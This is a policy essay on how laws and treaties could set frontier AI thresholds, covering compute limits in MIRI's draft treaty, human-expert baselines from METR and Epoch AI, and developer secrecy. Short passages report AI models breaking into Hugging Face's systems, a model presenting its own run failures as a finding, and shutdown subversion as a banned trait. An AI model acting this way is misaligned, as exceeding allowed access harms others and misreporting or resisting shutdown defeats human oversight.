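Changing the limits would change what governments had committed to. A country without large AI companies gives up little by accepting a ban on million-dollar training runs. Three years later, lower limits would require it to police ordinary university research and track single chips, and neither its parliament nor its government would have voted on that.

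Models trained before a change would stay legal, because the draft bans training runs and not the possession of models. But it has no transition rule for a run already under way. A laboratory halfway through a two-month run when the Director-General issued an emergency order would presumably have to stop. Carrying on would be risky, because the draft treats any unauthorised development above the limits as aimed at superintelligence, which can justify sanctions or force.

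### The objections and the drafters' replies

One objection is that the draft sets no floor on how low the technical body can move the limit, and no maximum for a single change. Scher and colleagues answer that changes have to survive a veto, and they recognise that overzealous officials could otherwise impose misguided restrictions "for little-to-no benefit". They also argue that the rules can adapt faster if few states have to agree. The veto protects Washington and Beijing, which can each refuse any number they dislike, but it doesn't protect the other parties, which would have good reason to insist on a floor before ratifying.

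The limit would also depend on contested estimates of how fast efficiency improves. If efficiency doubles every year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP should fall to 1.25 × 10^23 after three years. At Anson Ho's best guess of a tenfold improvement each year, it should fall to 10^21, which is 125 times lower. MIRI concedes that nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, and compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff, where the right response is to brake. This supports setting a low initial limit, but a technical body couldn't use it to decide how fast to lower the limit afterwards.

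A better reply for the drafters is that the technical body could test the models from monitored runs to measure what a given amount of compute can achieve. If the research ban held, algorithms would change little, and scaling laws would give more reliable predictions than they do now. No regulator today has evidence of that quality. Still, monitored runs may use only approved techniques, so the tests would reveal little about a better method that someone was hiding.

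Some critics doubt any movable limit can cope with rising efficiency. *Beyond the Threshold*, a forum post on compute governance, argues that moving thresholds cannot solve the problem, and cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as an example of clever design replacing compute. A reader of MIRI's post thought 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on one H100, might be enough for superintelligence, and concluded that a sensible plan should not depend on enforcing such a limit. Scher and colleagues largely share this worry. They expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if efficiency kept rising, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those computers. This is their main reason for restricting research as well as compute.

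Another objection is that lawful research could later become unlawful. The technical body could also change which research is restricted, and in an emergency the Director-General could do so immediately. States may not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, so a course that a professor taught last year could be forbidden this year. Most legal systems don't allow punishment for acts that were lawful at the time, so the professor would be safe from prosecution for last year's course. The professor would still lose unfinished projects and the use of equipment and years of training.

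Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but defend it as unavoidable. They want the restrictions to be narrow and to explicitly allow uses such as drug discovery and climate modelling. They also mention, as a model for treating researchers who can no longer work in their field, programmes that paid former Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful work. A treaty that gave a technical body this much power should probably go further and guarantee compensation and time to finish approved runs that pose no immediate danger.

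### Writing the future limits into the treaty

The alternative is to write a schedule of limits into the treaty itself, as the Montreal Protocol does with its dated percentage cuts. Parliaments would then know before ratifying that the limit for the third year was 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, and a university could plan its equipment and staff around the schedule. But the drafters would have to guess the rate of progress in advance. The table shows what happens if the treaty assumes threefold gains and the real rate differs.

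| Actual yearly gain in efficiency | Limit needed after three years | Error in the scheduled 3.7 × 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the research ban works | 10^24 FLOP | 27 times too low |
| 2-fold | 1.25 × 10^23 | 3.4 times too low |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^22 | None |
| 10-fold | 10^21 | 37 times too high |
| 50-fold | 8 × 10^18 | About 4,600 times too high |

A schedule of limits can be so strict that it ends harmless research, or so loose that it allows the systems the treaty was meant to prevent. So it works best as a default that a technical body can correct within stated bounds. For example, the parties could agree on limits for three years at a time and adopt the next set at the review conference that MIRI's draft already provides for. Between conferences, the technical body could cut a scheduled limit to as little as a tenth of its value, and any larger cut would need a vote of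 all the parties. At tenfold gains a year, this margin would run out during the second year, but the parties would expect this and could meet early.

A schedule can also raise the limit in small, regular steps, which would avoid a sudden jump in capabilities at the end of a pause. A board of experts could reverse the increases if someone discovered a much more efficient method.

### Fixed terms and milder treaties

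The campaign group ControlAI has also called for a worldwide limit. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, proposed both a global compute cap and the MAGIC consortium. *A Narrow Path* (2024) is a three-phase plan whose first phase would halt work on the most powerful models for 20 years. MIRI's draft has no end date. A fixed term gives states some certainty about how long they are bound, but a compute limit alone could not sustain a 20-year halt. After 20 years of threefold annual gains in algorithmic efficiency, a limit that began at 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 3 × 10^14, which one A100 chip performs in about a second. Any long halt therefore depends on slowing research or controlling what people do with AI.

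The preamble to another draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, states the belief that nobody should create human-level AI until the international community is confident of controlling it. Such a clause is useful because it gives a technical body a condition for loosening a cap, though confidence is hard to measure.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a less restrictive treaty than MIRI's draft. Developers could train models above its compute threshold if they accepted audits of the model, their security and their management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. States could more easily trust a technical body to set this threshold than MIRI's, because if the body lowered it too far, a university would face an unnecessary audit instead of having to abandon the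 work.

One proposed line could rise over time instead of falling. The Centre for Future Generations' *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* set it at 10^25 FLOP to mark the point beyond which nobody knew what models could do, and would raise it once models above it turned out to be safe.

### What governments have signed up to

In September 2025, a group of scientists and former political leaders launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, and to hold all advanced developers to "shared thresholds". The statement doesn't give numbers for these thresholds or propose a way to revise them.

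A year later Finland and Norway led a similar appeal from governments. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) appeared on 21 September with signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, but none from the United States or China. It asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help with verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* in October that the EU supports the plan despite American resistance to global rules.

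The call gives the proposed institution no stated power over thresholds. Its authority to set standards might come to include them, but the text doesn't specify who would choose them, who would decide that a model had crossed one, or how they would change. The power to call a meeting is also much weaker than the power to lower a limit. It might still be a realistic first step, because governments that would never let an outside body restrict their companies may agree to meet when that body raises an alarm.

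Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) on 9 November. The signatories want common evaluation tools that "keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities". The tests would therefore change as models improved, but the declaration sets no threshold for the results and names no body to revise one. Later that month, the European Commission was looking towards a global deal now that the American midterm elections were over, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

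## Lines drawn at the level of human experts

A drafter can base the threshold on human performance instead of relying on a technical body to keep lowering a compute limit. The rule then applies to any AI system that does a task as well as a skilled person, or that lets an unskilled person do it. But someone has to choose the people, the tasks and the tools, and each choice affects where the line falls.

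### Novices, specialists and whole organisations

The most detailed wordings are in the safety policies that AI companies write for themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective since July, defines several thresholds by reference to human skill levels. One covers AI systems that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. This is a test of uplift, meaning how much better a person performs with AI than without it. Another covers AI that lets a well-funded team develop a new weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred "world-leading specialists".

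Anthropic would consider its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if efficiency and compute together normally multiply ninefold in a year, they would have to multiply about 81-fold (9 × 9).

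OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also combines different measures. A model reaches its "High" level for AI self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 includes a level at which AI can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

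In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a legal threshold based on human performance. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the banned systems in two ways. One definition covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

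The bill also bans systems with certain "precursor" traits. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* quotes the senator's office on "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". Testers don't need a human baseline for a trait like this, because they can check directly whether a system resists being switched off.

| Wording | Who the yardstick is | What a tester must measure |
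|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | A person with basic technical training | That person's results with and without AI |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A world-leading specialist | Whether a team can manage without one |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A mid-career engineer assisting each researcher | The researchers' gain over 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Any AI research team at Google | Whether AI can do all its work |
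| Anthropic, automated research | All its researchers and engineers, or its progress without AI | Replacement, or the pace of progress |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | "Human", with no level of skill given | Performance across many domains |

### How researchers build a baseline

A human-expert baseline records how well skilled people do on a set of tasks. The best-known one for AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used it to define a measure called the 50% time horizon. The method, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also describes, has four steps.

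1. METR recruits people with relevant expertise, mostly in software and machine learning, and times them on each task.
2. It averages the times of the successful attempts. If nobody succeeds, it estimates a time.
3. It gives the same tasks to an AI system and records which ones the system completes.
4. It fits a curve showing how the system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer for people. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

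The curve has the form 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *t* is the time a task takes a person, *h* is the system's horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls. If *b* is 1 and the horizon is 27 hours, the system completes 75% of nine-hour tasks and 25% of 81-hour tasks. It reaches 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes or less.

The choice of experts affects the result. METR's experts did not know the code they worked on, according to a review of its research, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Someone who worked with that code every day might have finished sooner, which would have made the tasks count as shorter and lowered every model's horizon.

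If the law refers to the best expert, the threshold also depends on how many people are tested. If skill follows a normal distribution, the best of five people will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. A regulator could therefore raise the threshold just by testing more people. The median would hardly change, which makes it a better basis for a legal threshold.

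*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* notes that METR has played down its data on how often people fail, because its participants had little incentive to finish long tasks. If tired or badly paid people give up, a model can look superhuman by comparison. The post still argues for comparing models with these imperfect human success rates, because people also fail at long tasks. On this measure, time horizons had been doubling every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months on METR's fixed 50% line over the same period.

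Many baselines are much weaker than METR's. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 baselines and concluded that existing methods lacked the rigor and documentation needed for reliable comparisons between people and AI. They wrote a checklist for designing, running and reporting baselines. A law that uses the phrase "human expert" could require developers to follow such a checklist, so that two laboratories testing the same model would at least measure the same thing.

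### METR's time horizons in November 2026

In March 2025 the leading model's time horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

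Kinniment and colleagues also find these capabilities harder to measure than before. One reason is that models become too capable for the tasks. Most of METR's original tasks took contractors eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The revised set in *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) more than doubled the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours, but only to 31. The November update added much longer tasks.

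*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million. At the current pace, models would go from a 27-hour horizon to a 32-hour horizon within a month.

Other tasks are hard to score. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below" for models a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

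The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A reported horizon of 27 hours could then really be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, so a regulator enforcing a 24-hour line could not be sure that a model had crossed it. But at the current pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in about four months, so even a poor measurement would date the crossing fairly well.

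In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A law with thresholds at 30 minutes and 5 hours might therefore seem to space them evenly while giving developers very different amounts of warning.

### Why Epoch AI's test looks worse for the models

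Epoch AI grades models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics, using the list of requirements its graders would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 100% means Epoch would be content to automate the task. In October the best models scored 65%, and all their work would have needed revision. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

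By November Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests that a regulator can't yet save money by having AI do this grading.

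METR and Epoch AI hold models to different standards. METR's headline figure requires success half the time, while Epoch's standard requires work that an employer would accept without changes. METR's figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, which developers can use to train models automatically. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. METR also timed experts who were new to the code, while Epoch's employees know their organisation's methods and style. When METR used tasks that needed judgement, its results looked much more like Epoch's.

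A rule covering AI that "performs as well as a human expert" would thus apply to today's best models under one reasonable test and exempt them under another. A drafter has to choose the test according to the danger. A criminal looking for flaws in software can try many times and needs only one success, so a 50% line may be too lenient. If the concern is AI replacing a research team, Epoch's standard is closer to what matters, because one unnoticed mistake can ruin months of work.

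### A model that beats some experts on some tasks

Suppose a regulator tests a model on 100 research tasks from many fields. The model beats the median expert on 70 tasks and the best expert on 30 of those. It therefore falls between the two on 40 tasks and does no better than the median expert on the other 30.

| Wording | Has the model crossed it? |
|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar: matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks | Probably, if "human" means a typical expert; doubtful if it means the best |
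| Anthropic: significantly helps someone with basic training to make a weapon | These scores cannot settle it; testers would have to watch novices work with the model |
| Anthropic: stands in for a world-leading weapons specialist | Only if its strengths include the steps that require the specialist |
| Anthropic: replaces the entire research staff | Almost certainly not, if the 30 weak tasks are a necessary part of the work |
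| MIRI's draft treaty: substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks | No |

The Act and MIRI's draft treaty both aim to ban superintelligence, but one could start to cover AI systems years before the other. *Reason* magazine argued in November 2026 that the Act would criminalise today's AI. That reading is plausible if AI is compared with an ordinary person, who would do badly on most of the 100 tasks. The sponsors could remove the ambiguity by specifying the level of skill and the share of tasks. Choosing the best expert and 90% of tasks would make the ban much narrower, but a very dangerous system could then escape it because of one weak area.

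An average across all tasks can also hide the fact that a model has passed expert level in one domain. A model could fail every task in law and history and still surpass all experts at designing viruses. For specific dangers, a separate line for each domain works better than one based on a share of all tasks.

### Does the line stay still?

Human ability changes slowly, but the line can still move, for example if the experts used as the baseline start working with AI. If AI halved the time experts needed for every METR task, and METR timed them working that way, the 27-hour horizon would become 13.5 hours although the model had not changed. The baseline would then partly follow the AI frontier, as the EU's definition does explicitly.

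Banning AI from the test room only partly solves this. Experts who have relied on AI for years may have lost some of the skills they once used without it. They would then take longer, and a model would cross the line sooner than if they had kept those skills. New methods of training experts could have the opposite effect and make the line harder to cross.

Changing the tasks also changes the result. Epoch AI removed a chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. This kept the test useful, but removing a task can lower a model's score. If a model scores 100% on one task and 65% on each of four others, its average is 72%. Without the task it has mastered, its average is 65%. A law that used such an average would have to fix the tasks in advance or recalculate earlier scores.

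A rule-maker can also change which humans the AI is compared with. From March 2025 Anthropic had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic (2026) stated on its policy web page in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it published a complete rewrite of the policy. The current version has no entry-level threshold, although it acknowledges that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might be sensible. Anthropic had reason to drop a test it could no longer apply well. But the change moved the line from a junior researcher to the whole staff just as its models were approaching the old line, which would have been harder to do if the threshold had been set by statute.

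### Freezing the baseline

One remedy is to compare AI with what people could do at a fixed date. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons depends on what a team could do with the model that would "otherwise" require a leading specialist, and Anthropic suggests in a footnote imagining a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's 2025 framework likewise compares the help a model gives a novice with the help that tools available in 2021 could give.

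Fixing the baseline at a set date lets the rule cover large gains that build up in small steps. Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of making a weapon without AI, each new model adds ten percentage points, and the threshold is a gain of 25 points. The third model crosses the threshold, with a gain of 30 points, if it is compared with the novice without AI, but no model crosses it if each is compared only with the one before. Using today's tools as the baseline would repeat the reasoning behind American export limits, which exempt a product once rivals can get something similar.

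But researchers can no longer test people as they were in 2023. They can keep old results, but only for old tasks, and developers sometimes train models to do well on published tests. For a new task, researchers have to estimate how people would have performed in 2023. The best they can do is collect baselines early, keep some tasks secret, and time people working without AI while many still can.

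Anthropic's test of doubled progress has the same weakness, because it requires a comparison with progress made without significant help from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) investigated the acceleration using internal data, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. The threshold of two is in the middle of that range. If AI was already helping Anthropic's researchers during the comparison period, the gain over work without AI is larger than this estimate.

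Days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. The day before, its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 had concluded that the model had not met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true, because the statement to investors concerns the company's research as a whole and the report concerns a single model. A law would have to specify whether the company's research or a single model triggers its duties.

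### After the line is crossed

Once a model crosses a line drawn at the level of human experts, it stays over that line even as newer models improve. This suits lasting dangers, such as a model that can guide a novice through making a weapon. But once every new model is better than the best expert, the line no longer helps a regulator decide which models to examine first.

A law could set a series of lines, from the novice to the specialist to the whole organisation, with heavier duties at each. This only delays the problem, because there is no human standard above the largest and best organisations. Time horizons have a practical limit too, because although a task can always be longer, timing people on it soon becomes too slow. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will pass a working year of 2,000 hours in under two years. Timing one person on a task of that length would take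 a year, during which horizons would grow tenfold.

For systems beyond that point, a regulator could use the human line as a permanent trigger for duties such as protection against theft. It could also use a frontier-relative or indexed line to choose which models to examine most closely.

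## Finding the frontier when developers keep it secret

A frontier-relative or indexed line works only if somebody knows where the frontier is, and developers keep much of that information secret. A law could define the frontier as the most advanced models that people can buy or download, the most advanced models that companies use internally, or the largest training runs under way, whose results nobody knows yet.

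Released models are the easiest to study, but a model can do harm before its release. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI's technical report found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

### How far ahead unreleased models are

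Retraction Watch reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts produced by a model it had not released (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). They contained solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. A regulator who judged the frontier by the products on sale that morning would have underestimated it. OpenAI chose when to reveal these results and could have kept them secret for longer.

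METR's investigation of Anthropic, which used scores for internal as well as public models, gives a rough idea of the gap. Mowshowitz argues that the public scores alone could fit a single jump in progress, with the Mythos model, and otherwise the old pace, but that the internal scores rule this out. In a forum comment, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, estimated from METR's chart that two internal models were only about three weeks of progress ahead of public models with the same dates. But dprkay took these to be versions of the same underlying models, so the estimate doesn't show how far ahead an entirely new internal model might be.

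If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a three-week lead would shift an indexed compute line by about 10%, and a six-month lead by a factor of 2.2.

Even less is public about training runs in progress. METR saw forecasts of a future Anthropic model's results, but outsiders usually learn about a run only when the developer releases the model or chooses to discuss it.

### What OpenAI's loss record revealed

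In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first large training run, before post-training, and the loss measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to the token (a word or part of one) that comes next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A model that always gives the right token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and better predictions lower the loss.

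The record of pretraining loss covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. At the old rate, the probability a model typically assigns to the right token rises by about 2% a year, and at the new rate by about 17%.

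Outsiders could have guessed some of this. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a forum comment, notes that people in the field already knew OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. The company's president had also described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, the jump reflects delayed progress arriving all at once and may not continue. But outsiders could not have known how large the change was, or that OpenAI had an internal model with a lower loss than anything it had released. The size of the change is also somewhat uncertain, because OpenAI acknowledges testing the models on a small amount of data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a worry that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement.

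The record also leaves out training compute, which a compute formula needs. It plots loss against dates, and Raschka would still like to see the same chart against training compute. A regulator whose threshold was a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run could not have used OpenAI's disclosure to update that threshold.

Pachocki proposes that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and setting out drawbacks of such limits. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves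 can be compared. The curves therefore don't show which company is ahead.

Loss also misses gains from post-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for good results. A limit on loss would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, and a frontier defined by loss would not reflect the improvement.

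### What developers publish and what Epoch AI estimates

Companies have become more secretive about training compute. In 2024, several told the compilers of a transparency index for the first time how many operations they had used to train their main models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found that the average transparency score had fallen from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training compute was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. AI21 Labs, one of the three most open companies, had reported 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

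Erben and colleagues found that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was the only maker of reasoning models, which compute for longer before answering, to have shared detailed information about its training methods or use of compute. Epoch AI reported that two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed what they spent on computing for research and development when they went public in 2026. Securities law required the disclosure, which companies rarely make voluntarily.

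Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that there is limited data on the training runs of closed frontier models after early 2025. The largest known run, Grok 4's, dates from 2025, which may reflect secrecy more than a slowdown.

When a developer doesn't disclose a model's training compute, Epoch AI estimates it from the hardware and training time, from the model's size and data, or from benchmark scores. These estimates can be off by a factor of two or more, and Epoch gives no estimate for a few models.

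Epoch AI also estimates how much computing power each leading developer uses, based on power capacity, financial filings and data on large data centres. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the estimates in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Developer | Estimate for December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
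| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Only OpenAI, of the five companies, has disclosed its total capacity over time, in gigawatts of electrical power. These totals cover everything the companies do with their chips, including serving customers, so they put an upper limit on the size of a training run but don't show how large any run was.

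### Whether unreleased models fall under the AI Act

Andrš argues that companies cannot assume a model they keep in-house is outside the AI Act, even though the Act's exclusion for research and prototyping suggests that it is.

The Act's text gives this some support. Recital 97, part of the explanatory preamble, treats a model as on the market if its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use in the EU. The Act could therefore cover the model inside a coding assistant that only the company's engineers in Paris use. Recital 97 exempts a model used for purely internal processes, but only if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for the next commercial model might not qualify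 for this exemption.

Two good replies are that a recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot create a duty by itself, and that a company could keep the model out of its EU offices. Most likely, the Act covers some internal models but not those used only by researchers outside the EU.

Whether an internal model raises the frontier for everyone else is a separate question. Article 3(64) compares a model with the capabilities "recorded in" the most advanced general-purpose models. If a developer tests its internal model and tells nobody the results, the capabilities may be recorded inside the company, but competitors cannot compare their own models with them.

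### When it pays to announce and when to stay silent

Suppose a law sets its threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. That run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold is 5 × 10^25. Another company has secretly completed a run of 5 × 10^27. With full information, the threshold would be ten times higher, at 5 × 10^26. Developers of models between the two thresholds therefore have duties that the formula should have lifted. The secret model is above both thresholds, but the regulator doesn't know it exists and spends its time on models trained with 1% to 10% as much compute.

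Under a frontier-relative rule, a higher frontier relaxes the duties of everyone below it. A company with several medium-sized models therefore gains by announcing a large training run, or by exaggerating one. A company whose models are all near the top gains nothing from an announcement, because it stays covered while its competitors are exempted. It may prefer to keep quiet so that they still have to comply.

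Developers have a reason to hide progress if reporting it tightens the rule. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the technical body could lower the limit of 10^24 FLOP when training methods improve. Suppose a laboratory finds a method that is three times as efficient. If it reports this, the limit should fall to 3.3 × 10^23. If it says nothing, it can go on training at 10^24 and get models as capable as the old methods would have produced with 3 × 10^24. Secrecy also keeps the method from competitors, so the laboratory has a commercial reason to hide it too.

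Even a threshold that a company sets for itself can affect how it presents its evidence. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is the threshold in its own policy. In the private version of the report, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it considered exceeding two plausible, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from that July's models was low, but said they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. The public wording was compatible with the private estimate but didn't tell readers how close the company was to its threshold.

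Export rules create other incentives. Under the AI Diffusion Framework, a company had reason not to publish a strong model's weights, because that could free its competitors' closed models from export controls too. Under the SCALE Act, a Chinese chipmaker that wanted protection from American imports could understate its production, while Chinese buyers of American chips would want that production to look as large as possible.

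A model's test results may also understate its ability, so a low score is weak evidence that the frontier has not moved.

### Checking what developers report

The obvious remedy is to make developers report their largest runs to a regulator in confidence. METR's work at Anthropic is a useful trial of this. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw internal data, including data on training compute. At that staffing level, watching the five largest developers all year would take 12 or 13 people, about a third of the EU's evaluation unit.

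Anthropic took part voluntarily, however. A law would have to compel developers to report and punish false reports. It should also require the reports early. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers notify the regulator when they commit resources to pretraining, so that it knows about runs under way as well as finished models.

A regulator can check the training compute a developer declares by calculating it in two ways. The first is to multiply the number of chips by their useful speed and the length of the training run. For example, 200,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would reach about 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 70 days. The second is to apply the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per token of data, which also gives 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP for a model with a trillion parameters and 80 trillion tokens. To declare a tenth of that and pass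 both checks, the developer would have to falsify its hardware records and its description of the model in matching ways. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so this method catches large lies better than small ones, and it can't detect a run that the developer never declares.

Cloud and data-centre records can help to find secret training runs. A run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times the size of Grok 4's, would occupy about 1.6 million H100s for 90 days if each chip averaged 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. That was nearly all of OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025, so the company could hardly have hidden such a run while serving its customers. If its capacity quadruples in 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years, the run would need less than a quarter of it and would be quite feasible to hide.

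Inspectors would need records of who uses the chips as well as who owns them. Anthropic, for instance, rents an entire data centre built by xAI, a competitor. Inspectors would also have to look beyond the famous companies, because Epoch AI thinks the five largest developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If a record showed that a customer used a million chips for three months, inspectors still couldn't tell from that record whether the customer had trained one large model, run thousands of experiments or answered users' questions.

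Employees can reveal training runs that their company keeps secret. Legal protection for whistleblowers, which Erben and colleagues discuss, costs little and would be especially useful against a company that splits a run between several data centres or mislabels it. But regulators can't count on someone coming forward, and a tip seldom includes a figure precise enough for a formula, so tips are more useful as a reason to send inspectors.

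To assess developers in countries that don't cooperate, governments would have to rely on intelligence agencies and put the details in a classified annex, as the SCALE Act would. Agencies can probably find large data centres and estimate their power use, but learning what happens inside is harder. A company that disputes the resulting threshold cannot see the evidence, and an administration that wants a higher or lower number can choose among uncertain estimates with little risk of being contradicted.

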